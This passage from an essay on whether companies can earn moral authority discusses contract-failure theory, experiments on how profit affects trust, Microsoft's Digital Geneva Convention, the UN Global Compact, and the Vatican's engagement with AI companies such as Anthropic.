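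If a company takes the £100 and delivers only £60 worth of grain, it has an extra £25 for its owners, and nobody may ever find out. Competition would solve this problem for a grocer, whose customers can see half-empty bags, but a dishonest aid company can spend part of its £25 on advertising and take donors away from an honest one.

A non-profit that delivers £60 worth of grain also has £25 left, but its directors can't pay themselves a dividend. They might spend the money on more grain, or waste it on a nicer office or generous salaries. The ban on dividends therefore makes cheating less rewarding but doesn't remove the temptation. The donor has a reason to choose the non-profit even if the people who run both organisations are equally honest.

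The same reasoning applies to authority. A government that takes an outside body's word about a danger is in much the same position as the donor. It gives up money or freedom of action, often for the benefit of other people or later generations, and it may never learn whether the advice was good. If the adviser can keep the gains from misleading it, the government has good reason to be suspicious.

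*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, criticises Hansmann for treating donors and customers alike, and argues that contract failure helps explain only the non-profits that donors support. Customers can often judge a service for themselves. This criticism does little to weaken the argument about moral authority, because an audience that defers to a body on a distant problem is more like a donor than a customer.

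A more recent and more damaging article in the *American Business Law Journal*, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), concludes that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit companies, and that it is a mistake to compare only what their managers would gain from cheating. The possible losses also matter. The owner of a well-known company could lose the whole value of the business if customers discovered a fraud, while the director of a charity might lose only a job. Oxfam's concealment of misconduct in Haiti also shows that people can mislead the public to protect an organisation that pays them no dividends.

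Hansmann's argument therefore gives audiences a reason to doubt companies, but it doesn't show that companies can't be selfless. The owner of an aid company might deliver every sack of grain that donors paid for and take nothing, but donors can't distinguish this owner from a cheat. Anything that made cheating unprofitable, such as an independent audit, would reduce the doubt, and some companies have adopted special legal forms partly for this reason.

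### What people infer from profit

Hansmann's donor reasons carefully about incentives, but most people probably judge an organisation much faster. In *Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent*, Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner (2010) showed 127 people at Stanford University a laptop bag sold by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. One group saw a Mozilla web address ending in .com, and the other saw one ending in .org. Both groups then rated Mozilla from 1 to 7 on a list of traits.

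People who saw .org rated Mozilla higher for being warm, kind and generous than people who saw .com did (4.22 against 3.64), but lower for competence (5.29 against 5.64). The gaps were about 0.57 and 0.37 standard deviations. The domain ending was a weak cue, since even the .org group leaned towards thinking that Mozilla was a for-profit business. The researchers found similar gaps when they told some of another 123 people outright that Mozilla was a non-profit and the rest that it was a for-profit business, though these gaps only just reached statistical significance.

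In a second experiment, with 125 people, an online shop's perceived competence predicted willingness to buy a bag from it, but its perceived warmth didn't. A company that sells bags therefore has little reason to worry about seeming cold. A company that wants moral authority has a bigger problem, because people doubt the qualities it most needs. Still, a good record might overcome a handicap of half a point on a seven-point scale.

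People also seem to associate profit with harm. *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) reports seven studies of American attitudes. The more profit people thought a large company made, the more harm they thought it did to society, and they expected more harm from an organisation labelled "for-profit". The economics website Econlib, describing an earlier draft, reports a correlation of −0.67 between how profitable people thought an industry was and how much good they thought it did (−1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites). The researchers argue that people readily see how profit can reward harmful conduct but overlook how it can reward useful conduct.

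Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider this distrust excessive. *The Psychologist* reports that more profitable companies tend to do better on measures such as environmental responsibility and philanthropy, although rich companies can also afford to give more. Unfair distrust hinders a company seeking moral authority as much as fair distrust does. But people don't distrust all companies equally. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Why people distrust companies that make profit* says that people think some companies care about profit and others about helping society.

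### When a good deed also pays

Doing good to overcome distrust can backfire on a company. Daniel Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million in nine years for causes such as AIDS and breast cancer research. When the public learned that it was a for-profit business and that Pallotta earned nearly $400,000 a year, there was an outcry, and the company soon collapsed. According to Pallotta, the charities lost money too, as donations from one annual fund-raiser fell from $71 million to $11 million.

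Newman and Cain (2014), in *Tainted Altruism*, tested whether people object to this kind of gain even when it takes nothing from the charity. In one experiment, they described a department store owner who wanted more customers. Some people read that the owner had spent millions on advertising, and others that the owner had given millions to charity for the good publicity. People thought worse of the owner who gave to charity. Newman and Cain argue that readers compare this owner with someone who would have given for nothing, but don't consider that the advertiser could have given to charity. Readers who were reminded that the donor could simply have bought advertising preferred the donor.

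In another experiment, people judged a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to get a date with her. They thought worse of him if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked at a coffee shop.

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) recruited 501 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and registered their analysis in advance. They found a large gap of 0.84 standard deviations between the two store owners, and people also considered the donor more deceptive. In *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, Hafenbrädl (2026) repeated the volunteer experiment and found a smaller gap of 0.39 standard deviations, then looked for ways to eliminate it. The table gives average ratings, mainly of how moral the person seemed, on scales from 1 to 9.

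| Experiment | People | Good deed done for gain | Plain self-interest | Good deed, after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman and Cain, store owner | 145 | 5.70 | 6.34 | 6.53 (reminder that the owner could have bought advertising) |
| Alcala and colleagues, store owner | 501 | 5.28 | 6.76 | 6.56 (same reminder) |
| Hafenbrädl, volunteer | 798 | 4.63 | 5.33 | 5.07 (the man admits his motive) |
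| Hafenbrädl, resort owner who cleans a beach | 601 | 6.53 | 7.15 | 6.98 (the owner doesn't advertise the clean-up) |
| Hafenbrädl, drug company owner | 1,195 | 6.32 | 7.45 | 7.99 (the owner tells investors about the profit) |

Hafenbrädl argues that people treat praise, trust and status as rewards for sacrifice. Someone who claims these rewards without sacrificing anything appears to be cheating, and people judge this more harshly than honest selfishness. The drug company owner in the last row plans to give medicine to poor people for free and to make $7 million from it elsewhere. People rate her below an owner with no charitable plan if she tells investors only about the free medicine, but above that owner if she also tells them about the profit.

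The drug company result counts against the claim that profit rules out moral esteem, since people gave an openly profit-seeking owner 7.99 out of 9. But it also suggests a difficulty for companies. Moral authority is a kind of status, so a company that claims to be selfless is asking for the reward that people reserve for sacrifice. If it admits to making money, it can avoid looking deceptive, but it gives up its claim to be selfless. Hafenbrädl concludes that people who admit their gain escape punishment but earn less credit than people who make a sacrifice.

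Newman and Cain found a milder effect with a real company. They asked 206 people about the clothing company Gap, which had promised half the profit from certain products to the fight against diseases including AIDS. People who read only about the donation rated Gap's morality at 7.12, while those who read nothing about it gave a rating of 5.86. Those who were also told that Gap kept the other half of the profit rated its morality at 5.93, about the same as if they had never read about the donation, although they did like the company less.

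Most of these results are opinions about imaginary people, given with nothing at stake. Hafenbrädl therefore also ran a game in which 1,522 people decided how much of 30 cents to entrust to a stranger. They had already said how much they would send to someone they knew nothing about. If the stranger had given to charity only after being offered a bonus, and announced the gift without mentioning the bonus, people sent 5.6 cents less than before. If the stranger admitted to the bonus, they sent 2.6 cents less. But people did not send noticeably more to strangers who had given without any bonus, so the game is stronger evidence that giving for a bonus reduces trust than that selfless giving increases it.

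### Payment for upholding a standard

None of these experiments involved telling others how they ought to behave, as a body with moral authority often does. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) comes closer. In its game, one player received $20 and chose whether to keep it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 away from the first, and in some versions earned a bonus for doing so.

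In an experiment with 668 people, players shared less when the punisher was paid a bonus, even though paid punishers fined selfish players 72 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for unpaid ones. Players began sharing less before anyone had fined them. Paid punishers also fined generous players more often, which might explain part of the effect. But in another experiment Alam and Rai gave 994 people a computer-controlled punisher that fined only selfishness, and after eight rounds players with a "paid" punisher were still sharing less.

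The researchers suggest that payment obscures the moral message. A player fined by someone with nothing to gain understands that keeping the money was wrong, whereas a player fined by someone who earns a bonus may think the punisher just wanted the bonus. This is the best experimental evidence that profit can weaken an attempt to uphold a standard. But it concerns individuals rather than companies, and payment no longer made a clear difference when players knew that punishers could fine only those who had kept everything.

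Punishers in this game also earned more each time they punished. Few people distrust judges for drawing a salary, but many would distrust them if they earned a commission on every conviction. Similarly, a software company that calls for a ban on landmines makes money, but not from the ban. A company could therefore be disinterested on some subjects while making money from others.

A sceptic can reply that every good cause brings good publicity, and the store owner experiments show that people count publicity as a gain. But publicity is usually worth less than a law that brings in customers or shuts out competitors. Audiences would likely be more suspicious of a company that stood to gain from such a law, though neither Newman and Cain nor Hafenbrädl tested the difference. If so, profit would rule out moral authority mainly on subjects where the company's business is at stake, which are often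 the subjects it knows most about.

### Friedman and other people's money

The economist Milton Friedman raised a different objection in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, published in *The New York Times Magazine* in 1970. He argued that a company's managers are employees of its owners and have a duty to run the business as the owners wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom.

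Suppose a manager spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires and more than is good for the company, because cleaner air is good for society. Friedman argued that shareholders pay for this if profits fall, customers if prices rise, and employees if wages fall. The manager is in effect taxing these people and deciding how to spend the money, although nobody elected the manager to do either. Friedman also doubted that managers would choose well, because knowing how to run a company doesn't mean knowing how to cure inflation or poverty.

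Friedman's argument is about duty rather than authority, but it creates a dilemma for a company that claims to be selfless. If a good deed increases profits, it looks like self-interest. If it reduces profits, the managers have given away other people's money rather than made a personal sacrifice. Hansmann's argument and the psychological experiments cast doubt only on whether people will believe a company is selfless, but Friedman's argument also casts doubt on whether it can be.

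The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because what matters is whether the people who bear the cost have agreed to it. People don't usually object when charities spend other people's money, because donors gave it for that purpose. Friedman accepted that a sole owner who gives up profit for a social aim is spending their own money, and that people may set up a corporation for a charitable purpose. Shareholders have agreed in much the same way if they buy into a company knowing that it will sometimes put a public aim ahead of their returns. One way to tell investors this in advance is to form a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a public purpose alongside returns.

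Shareholders' agreement doesn't fully answer the objection, because customers and employees may bear part of the cost without having agreed to it. It also wouldn't answer Friedman's complaint about unelected managers if the company began to make decisions that properly belong to governments. But advising a government is different from taxing its citizens, because a company that only gives advice leaves the decision with elected officials, at least if they have the knowledge and the will to reject the advice.

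Friedman also suspected that much talk of social responsibility was a cover for conduct that managers had chosen because it was profitable. That may be true of many companies, but a claim about motives needs evidence in each case. The most useful evidence would be a decision, made with the owners' knowledge, that clearly left them worse off and that an outsider could verify.

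## The view that companies can earn moral authority

Some scholars' findings suggest that a company may need less proof of selflessness than sceptics demand. If an audience creates authority by recognising it, having shareholders can't disqualify a company in advance. NGOs also have income and contracts to protect, yet some have moral authority. Companies have also led campaigns to change what others consider proper behaviour. Together, these points make the best case that a company could earn moral authority, although most of the scholars who made them weren't trying to defend companies.

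### Authority as recognition

In *Recognition and liquid authority*, Sending (2017) objects to treating authority as something an actor has. Researchers usually start with a list of sources of authority, such as law, expertise and morality, and check whether an organisation has the matching attributes. Sending accepts that this method describes who has authority, but argues that it can't explain how they got it. Many campaign groups claim to speak for the common good, for example, so the claim can't explain why governments listen to some of them and ignore others.

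Sending's own explanation, which draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, is that people and organisations working on the same problem compete for one another's recognition by standards that the most powerful among them have set. Those who want recognition defer to those who can give it. When Norway held an elected seat on the UN Security Council during the dispute over Iraq, the five permanent members asked to keep a weapons inspectors' report to themselves. Norway's diplomats supported the request, although it shut them out, because they wanted the permanent members to see them as team players.

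The standards can also change. From its founding in 1948 until the 1980s, the World Health Organization (WHO) was the leading authority on international health, and governments judged health policy largely by what doctors and public health experts thought of it. In 1978 a conference at Alma-Ata, in the Soviet Union, called for broad social and economic development to improve health. The United States and several organisations under its influence disliked this approach. The next year the Rockefeller Foundation and the World Bank held a meeting in Italy to design an alternative based on cheap, targeted treatments. The World Bank began lending for health, and governments increasingly asked whether a policy was cost-effective. By the early 1990s, most of the WHO's money came from donations outside its regular budget, and its assembly of member states didn't control them. To try to recover its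 position, the WHO set up a commission to show that spending on health was good for economic growth.

On Sending's account, others can recognise a company as an authority, but the company can't simply choose the standard by which they judge it. If governments reserve moral authority for bodies that seem selfless, a company has to seem selfless or get them to care about something else. The World Bank did the latter. It gained influence over health policy because governments had started to value efficiency, so it didn't have to seem more caring than doctors. A company that did the same would gain authority for its competence rather than its morals.

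### NGOs have interests too

An NGO can't pay its surplus to the people who run it, but it still needs money to survive. In *The NGO Scramble* (2002), the political scientists Alexander Cooley and James Ron examined how this need affects aid organisations. One of their cases was Goma, in what was then Zaire, where a huge number of Rwandan Hutus fled in 1994. Many organisers of the genocide against the Tutsi were among them. They took control of the refugee camps and diverted aid to their own forces.

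Relief agencies knew this was happening. Many worked under short contracts from the UN refugee agency and other donors, and had to compete for renewals. Cooley and Ron argue that the risk of losing a contract to a rival discouraged agencies from protesting or leaving. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew in protest, but most of the others stayed. Cooley and Ron also studied economic advisers in Kyrgyzstan and the monitoring of prisoners of war in Bosnia. They concluded that non-profits behave much like companies when they have to compete in a market.

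The agencies had a humane reason to stay in Goma, since most refugees were ordinary families who needed food and medicine, and Cooley and Ron didn't accuse relief workers of greed. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered, and a donor in 1994 couldn't have told either. That makes the agencies' position more like a company's than their reputation suggests.

Clifford Bob's *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005) examines why a few local movements become famous while many with similar grievances remain unknown. Bob compared the Zapatista rebels in Mexico with the Ogoni, a small ethnic group in Nigeria's oil region. The Ogoni first asked for political autonomy and a share of the oil revenue, and large Western NGOs turned them down. Their leader, the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, then presented them as victims of pollution by the oil company Shell, and environmental groups took up their cause. Human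 rights groups became more involved after the Nigerian government began arresting and killing Ogoni activists.

Bob found that NGOs tend to choose movements that suit their own goals, methods and supporters, not necessarily those in greatest need. Movements that understand this adapt their message to attract NGOs. Bob's findings show that NGOs choose which victims to support partly with their own future in mind, but not that the resulting campaigns were dishonest. The Ogoni's complaints about oil pollution, for instance, were true.

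In *Using Ideas Strategically* (2004), Susan Sell and Aseem Prakash compared companies and NGOs in two successive fights over patents. In the first, American drug, software and entertainment companies wanted every member of the new World Trade Organization to protect intellectual property. They described copying as piracy and warned that it was reducing American exports at a time when Americans were worried about foreign competition. In 1994 governments adopted the companies' main demands in the TRIPS agreement.

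In the second fight, NGOs including Médecins Sans Frontières argued that patents kept AIDS drugs too expensive for people in poor countries. In 2001 the WTO's members declared that TRIPS should not stop governments from protecting public health. Sell and Prakash found that the companies and the NGOs used much the same methods. Both built coalitions, supplied governments with information, took advantage of a crisis and described the problem in terms that favoured their solution. Sell and Prakash also found that both sides acted on principle and interest, and so rejected the idea that NGOs act on principle and companies on interest.

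However, using the same methods doesn't give two groups the same standing. The companies could rely on the American government, which threatened trade sanctions against countries with weak patent laws, and many governments signed TRIPS under that pressure. The NGOs had no comparable threat to make, so their success probably depended more on their standing.

These three studies show that NGOs can have moral authority without being disinterested, but they are weaker evidence that companies can have it. If competition for contracts makes even a relief agency keep quiet, it should affect a company with shareholders at least as much. NGOs may also keep their authority only because most people don't know about their interests, whereas everyone knows that a company wants to make money.

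### When companies promote norms

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who made the term "norm entrepreneur" standard in international relations, describe the life cycle of a norm. Its promoters first persuade some states to accept it. If enough do, others follow to avoid standing out, and eventually people stop questioning it. Most early research on this process looked at campaigners and international organisations, and treated companies as their targets.

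Flohr, Rieth and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Business in Global Governance*, asked when companies become norm entrepreneurs. One condition is a reputation that is easy to damage. According to Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez's chapter in Broeders and van den Berg's *Governing Cyberspace* (2020), the researchers found that companies selling to consumers were far more likely to promote norms than those selling to other businesses. A company's home country also matters. *Variations in Corporate Norm-Entrepreneurship* (2008), a conference paper by the same researchers, compared eight companies from France, Britain, Germany and South Africa. It linked the type of market economy a company came from to whether it merely accepted existing norms or helped to write new ones.

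Companies also have a commercial reason to spread a norm once they follow it. A company that pays for higher standards is at a disadvantage until its competitors pay for them too, so it may try to get them to adopt the same standards, which Nicole Deitelhoff and Klaus Dieter Wolf call levelling the playing field. *Unpacking Cyber Norms* (Hurel and Lobato, 2018), summarising work by Flohr and colleagues, notes that companies may act to avoid government regulation or out of ethical concern. They usually begin by changing their own conduct and offering it as a model for their industry, whereas NGOs try to change the behaviour of governments and companies through lobbying and shaming.

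These conditions help predict which companies will promote norms, but not whether others will follow them. They may even make others less likely to follow. A company with a vulnerable reputation and costly standards benefits when others adopt its norm, and experiments on mixed motives suggest that people will hold that benefit against it. Wolf and Schwindenhammer, two members of the same research group, argue in a paper summarised in HSFK's *From Business Case to Public Case?* that public institutions should oversee companies' rule-making so that it serves the public interest. On that view, companies need oversight even when they promote good norms.

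### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

Microsoft is an unusually good case for the view that companies can earn moral authority, because it tried to change how governments behave. On 14 February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, told a security conference in San Francisco that states were increasingly attacking civilians through the internet in peacetime. He cited North Korea's attack on the film studio Sony in 2014, the theft of company secrets, and hacking connected to elections in 2016. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in war, and Smith wanted governments to sign a digital equivalent for peacetime.

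Smith set out the proposal in Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017). Governments would promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They would report software flaws to the makers instead of keeping them secret for use in attacks. A new independent organisation would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Smith compared its role with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

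Smith also compared technology companies with the Red Cross, and said that they should act as a "neutral Digital Switzerland" that protects customers everywhere and never helps anyone attack them. This was close to a claim of moral authority, since it appealed to a value almost everyone shares and promised not to take sides. But the Red Cross doesn't sell anything to the civilians it protects, whereas Smith used the same article to describe new security features in Microsoft's email and office software.

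Gorwa and Peez trace the campaign partly to the scandal over PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained internet users' data. In 2007 Microsoft became the first company to take part, and Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The agency's access to Microsoft's data was more limited than some early reports implied, but many customers felt betrayed. That December, Microsoft joined Google, Apple and others in publicly asking for limits on government surveillance, and Smith compared government snooping with a cyberattack. Gorwa and Peez see the proposed convention as a later step in Microsoft's attempt to regain trust.

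Gorwa and Peez's explanation fits the timing and what Flohr and colleagues found about consumer-facing companies. It doesn't show that Smith was insincere, because someone who has learned from a scandal might behave the same way. Gorwa and Peez say that an interest in profit doesn't rule out real beliefs about how a business should behave, and they think Smith's personal commitment deserves more study.

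Events soon supported part of Smith's argument, that secret stockpiles of software flaws endanger civilians. In May 2017 malicious software called WannaCry locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. It used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows that the NSA had discovered and kept secret until someone leaked it. However, the attack also strengthened the case of critics who, as Hurel and Lobato report, blamed part of the problem on insecure software, because Microsoft had made and sold the products whose flaws it was asking governments to stop exploiting.

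### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord

Microsoft had faced complaints about its earlier proposals. According to the security website War on the Rocks, some officials asked in 2015 why the company suggested norms only for states. When it added norms for the industry in 2016, critics asked why no other company was making the case. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which Microsoft and 33 other companies announced in April 2018, partly answered both complaints.

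| Subject | What Microsoft asked of governments in 2017 | What companies promised in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Do not target technology companies, the private sector or critical infrastructure; show restraint in developing cyberweapons | Do not help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises" |
| Defence | Help companies detect, contain and recover from attacks | Protect all customers, whatever the attacker's motive |
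| Software flaws | Report them to the maker; do not stockpile, sell or exploit them | Work together on disclosing flaws and sharing information about threats |

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord grew to 110 companies by July 2019, and its *Towards Effective Cyber Diplomacy* (2021) gives a figure of more than 150. Facebook, Cisco and Dell were members, but Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms* recorded in June 2018 that Apple, Amazon and Google were not. In 2019 more than half of the members were American, and none came from China, Russia or Israel.

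Gorwa and Peez found the promises too vague to test. The members promised not to help attack innocent people and businesses, but didn't say whether they would help one state attack another. Sharing information about threats was already common in the industry. The accord also had no outside check on whether members kept their promises, unlike the Global Network Initiative, an older agreement among technology companies and human rights groups on privacy and free expression, which has independent assessors review its member companies. Global Partners Digital's *Microsoft's Tech Accord* (2018), a response from a civil society group, points out that the accord doesn't explicitly mention human rights.

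Members disagreed about what they had signed. Some described the accord as a way to fight cybercrime, and one compared it with NATO's promise of collective defence. Since scholars usually define norms as shared understandings, Gorwa and Peez concluded that the accord's norms were "neither shared nor understood". They suspected that many smaller companies had joined to appear beside Microsoft. But only 40 of the 110 members had issued a statement about joining, and several of the largest, including Facebook and Cisco, had said nothing. If publicity had been the only reason to join, more members would have advertised it.

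### How governments responded

Governments listened to Smith's proposal but did not agree to a treaty. In April 2017 the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, issued a declaration on cybersecurity, which Smith (2017) called an encouraging step. That November, Smith took the proposal to the United Nations. But a UN group of government experts had failed to reach agreement a few months earlier, and many governments saw little use for another process. Hurel and Lobato report that officials pointed to existing initiatives and struggled to see what a new convention would add. In their later chapter in *Governing Cyberspace*, they add that some states thought it illegitimate for a company to propose norms at all, while others feared that the proposal would undermine norms governments had already negotiated.

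The United States became somewhat more open about software flaws in November 2017, when it published its rules for deciding when to tell a manufacturer about one. But it reserved the right to keep some flaws secret, and the WannaCry attack had put pressure on it that had little to do with Microsoft's standing.

Microsoft had its clearest diplomatic success a year later, in November 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. French officials had planned it closely with Microsoft. About 50 governments supported it at first, along with companies and civil society groups. Its commitments were voluntary and more modest than those in Smith's convention. Russia and China did not join, and the United States joined only in 2021.

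Hurel and Lobato took a more generous view of the campaign than Gorwa and Peez did. They argued that Microsoft had gone beyond ordinary corporate self-regulation and was becoming a "quasi-diplomatic" actor, with its own diplomacy team and policy papers. They left open whether it would succeed, but thought it had set a precedent for other companies. They saw the campaign's main difficulty as governments' much greater readiness to accept Microsoft as a technical expert than as a participant in making international rules.

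### Whether this was authority or persuasion

One objection is that all of this was lobbying. A company can propose a norm, hire diplomats and persuade a government to act without anyone deferring to it. Three questions help to settle the matter: did an audience defer to the company, did it do so on the company's word, and did it do so because the company seemed selfless?

States showed little deference to Microsoft on its main request. No group of states adopted the convention or created the organisation to investigate attacks. France and the other supporters of the Paris Call responded to the campaign, but they made much weaker promises, and some would probably have made these anyway. Many companies signed the accord, though most promised little that they weren't already doing.

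The support that Microsoft did win is also easy to explain without assuming that governments deferred to it. France helped write the Paris Call and gained a leading role in a new area of diplomacy, which looks more like cooperation between partners than deference. Other governments could read the text and decide whether they agreed. Microsoft itself has asked only for a hearing, and in describing its diplomacy it quotes Smith's view that industry and civil society should have "a voice, not a vote".

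Governments sometimes take Microsoft's word on technical matters. The company runs centres where officials can inspect the source code of its products, but an interviewee told Hurel and Lobato that they knew of nobody in one country's government who had requested access. Officials there may have trusted Microsoft, or they may have lacked the staff to examine the code. If they trusted the company, they were relying mainly on its competence and on the damage it would suffer if they caught it cheating.

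Selflessness is the least plausible explanation for Microsoft's influence. Everyone could see that the company would benefit if states stopped attacking its customers and told it about flaws in its software, so those who listened can't have done so because they thought it had nothing to gain. There is hardly any sign that Microsoft had moral authority. It had expert authority because it could see attacks on a vast number of computers, and some market authority because so many governments and businesses used its products.

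Microsoft also gave up little to support its claim of neutrality. In October 2018, six months after the accord was launched, Smith wrote that the company would keep supplying technology to the US military. This didn't break the accord, which covers only cyberattacks on innocent people and businesses. The Red Cross, by contrast, can visit prisoners on both sides of a war because it refuses to help either side fight.

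A single failure is weak evidence against the general view, especially because Microsoft asked powerful states to give up weapons they valued. Surgeons and amputees spoke for the landmine campaign, and it also failed to persuade the United States, Russia or China. Governments have also ignored companies and NGOs when both made the same request. Members of the Tech Accord and many human rights groups objected to a UN treaty on cybercrime because they thought it would give states too much power to demand people's data, but the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. A fairer test would be a request that required a smaller sacrifice from governments and a larger one from the company, on a question where officials had to rely on the company's judgement.

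## The view that companies can only borrow moral authority from others

A view between those of the sceptics and the optimists holds that a company can get moral authority only by appearing beside a partner the audience already trusts, such as a church, a UN agency or a charity. People listen to the company because they trust its partner, and the partner keeps control because it can end the arrangement. Microsoft instead asked governments to accept it as a neutral party, and few did.

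Borrowing moral authority differs from delegation. A government that lets an industry write its own safety rules gives it a defined task, whereas a church that invites a company onto a platform may give it only a sign of approval, which onlookers have to interpret. Borrowed authority should also disappear if the partner leaves, while a company would keep authority it had earned.

### What each side gets and risks

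Suppose a mining company joins a human rights scheme that a charity runs. People who will never see the mine trust the charity and assume it wouldn't lend its name to a company that mistreats miners. They think better of the company, and may buy from it or press less hard for regulation. Competitors outside the scheme don't get this goodwill, so companies have a reason to join.

This reasoning depends on how well the charity checks its members. Membership is real evidence about the company if the charity's inspectors visit the mine, but very little evidence if the charity admits anyone who sends a letter. Even then, people who don't know the entry rules may be impressed.

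The charity may get money, access to managers, or some influence over how the company runs the mine. Money poses the greatest risk to its reputation. In 1997 the American Medical Association agreed to put its name on thermometers and other health products from the appliance maker Sunbeam in return for royalties, without testing them. Doctors protested, the association backed out, and it later paid Sunbeam nearly $10 million to settle a lawsuit. Access is a less obvious risk, because a charity that values its meetings with managers may hesitate to criticise them.

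The company also takes a risk. It has publicly accepted a standard that campaigners can quote back to it, and criticism from a partner who knows it well would hurt more than criticism from a stranger. But this risk worries a company only if the partner is willing to speak out or leave.

### The United Nations Global Compact

The Global Compact is a voluntary UN programme, launched in 2000, for companies that promise to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. To join, a company sends a letter of support from its chief executive. It must then report on its progress every year, but the UN doesn't verify the reports. Until 2009, a company could go four years without filing one before the UN removed it.

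The programme's founders deliberately made entry easy because they hoped that companies with serious problems would join, learn from better ones and gradually accept the principles as normal. Critics called the result "bluewashing", meaning that companies used their association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to distract people from their conduct.

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested which side was right. They followed 2,950 publicly traded American companies from 2000 to 2010, 42 of which joined the Compact. They used ratings by outside analysts, who recorded each company's "strengths" and "concerns" on human rights and the environment. A recycling programme or a written human rights policy counted as a strength. Hazardous waste, heavy emissions and labour scandals among suppliers counted as concerns. Strengths are cheap to acquire, while concerns are expensive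 to fix. Earlier research had also found that environmental concerns were related to how much a company polluted, but environmental strengths were not.

Berliner and Prakash measured how each member's ratings changed after joining and compared this with the change at non-members over the same years, because members already had more strengths and more concerns than other companies before they joined. They also compared members with companies of similar size and profit. Finally, they estimated the effect using only the part of membership predicted by how many companies in the same industry had already joined. The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations, and all are statistically significant.

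| Comparison | Change in strengths | Change in concerns |
|---|---|---|
| All non-members | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| Non-members of similar size and profit | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| Similar non-members in the same industry | +0.89 | +0.36 |
| Membership predicted from others in the industry | +5.08 | +3.53 |

In the first comparison, joining was associated with about one extra strength and half an extra concern. Members took more of the inexpensive steps, but their record on the costly ones got worse.

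The last row is hard to believe, because five standard deviations is an enormous change. A wave of criticism of an industry could push its companies into the Compact and also add to their concerns, which would exaggerate the estimate. Some concerns also depend on publicity, because the analysts recorded a labour concern when a company had a major recent controversy, and Compact membership may attract reporters. Berliner and Prakash looked for signs that members' concerns received closer scrutiny and found none, although their test couldn't account for lasting differences between individual companies. We can therefore be fairly confident that joining didn't improve the conduct of these 42 companies where improvement was expensive, but much less confident that it made their conduct worse.

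The study shows that the UN lent its name to companies without getting costly changes in return. It is weaker evidence that the companies borrowed moral authority this way, because Berliner and Prakash assumed that members gained goodwill and didn't measure it. We therefore don't know whether anyone trusted these companies more because of the UN.

Lending moral authority to companies can work better when outsiders check what the companies do. Berliner and Prakash cite research on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, whose members at first did little to reduce pollution. After the programme brought in independent monitors in 2005, members began to pollute less than non-members.

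### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies medical and social ethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. Microsoft and IBM signed it at the start, along with the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Brad Smith, who had proposed the Digital Geneva Convention, signed for Microsoft.

Signatories endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Transparency, for example, means that people should be able to understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. The Call has no inspectors or penalties, and its principles are so general that it would be hard to show that a company had broken one.

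Since then the Vatican has mostly added signatories. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and Cisco and a large group of leaders from Asian religions signed in 2024. The Vatican also got practical help through its relationship with Microsoft, including a detailed digital model of St Peter's Basilica. Nobody seems to have tested whether the companies that signed build AI differently from those that didn't, as Berliner and Prakash did for the Compact.

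The Vatican doesn't appear to require a signature for further cooperation. Roewe (2026), in *Why is AI company Anthropic helping launch Pope Leo XIV's encyclical?*, noted that the Vatican gave Anthropic a more prominent role than any signatory had received, although the company had never signed the Call.

### The launch of Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on how to protect human dignity as AI spreads, on 25 May 2026. Leo wrote that AI must be "disarmed". According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, he meant that people should keep the technology but reject the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". He also objected to companies imposing algorithms on everyone else without explanation or consent.

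Pope Leo presented his encyclical on AI in person, which popes don't usually do. He shared the platform with a panel that included Christopher Olah, an atheist and Anthropic co-founder who leads the company's research into what happens inside AI models. Investors valued Anthropic at about $900 billion at the time. The theologian Anna Rowlands, who was also on the panel, points out in *The story of Pope Leo's landmark text on AI technology* (Durham University, 2026) how odd it was to launch the text in front of the industry it criticised.

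The invitation benefited the Vatican. Rowlands recalls people asking beforehand how well equipped a pope was to comment on AI. A Vatican official told the National Catholic Reporter that Olah's presence showed how serious Leo was about engaging with the world. Hedges (2026), in *Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, reports a similar explanation from insiders. Anthropic therefore borrowed some of the Church's moral standing, while the Church borrowed some of Anthropic's expert standing, which helped with an audience that might otherwise have dismissed a pope's views on software.

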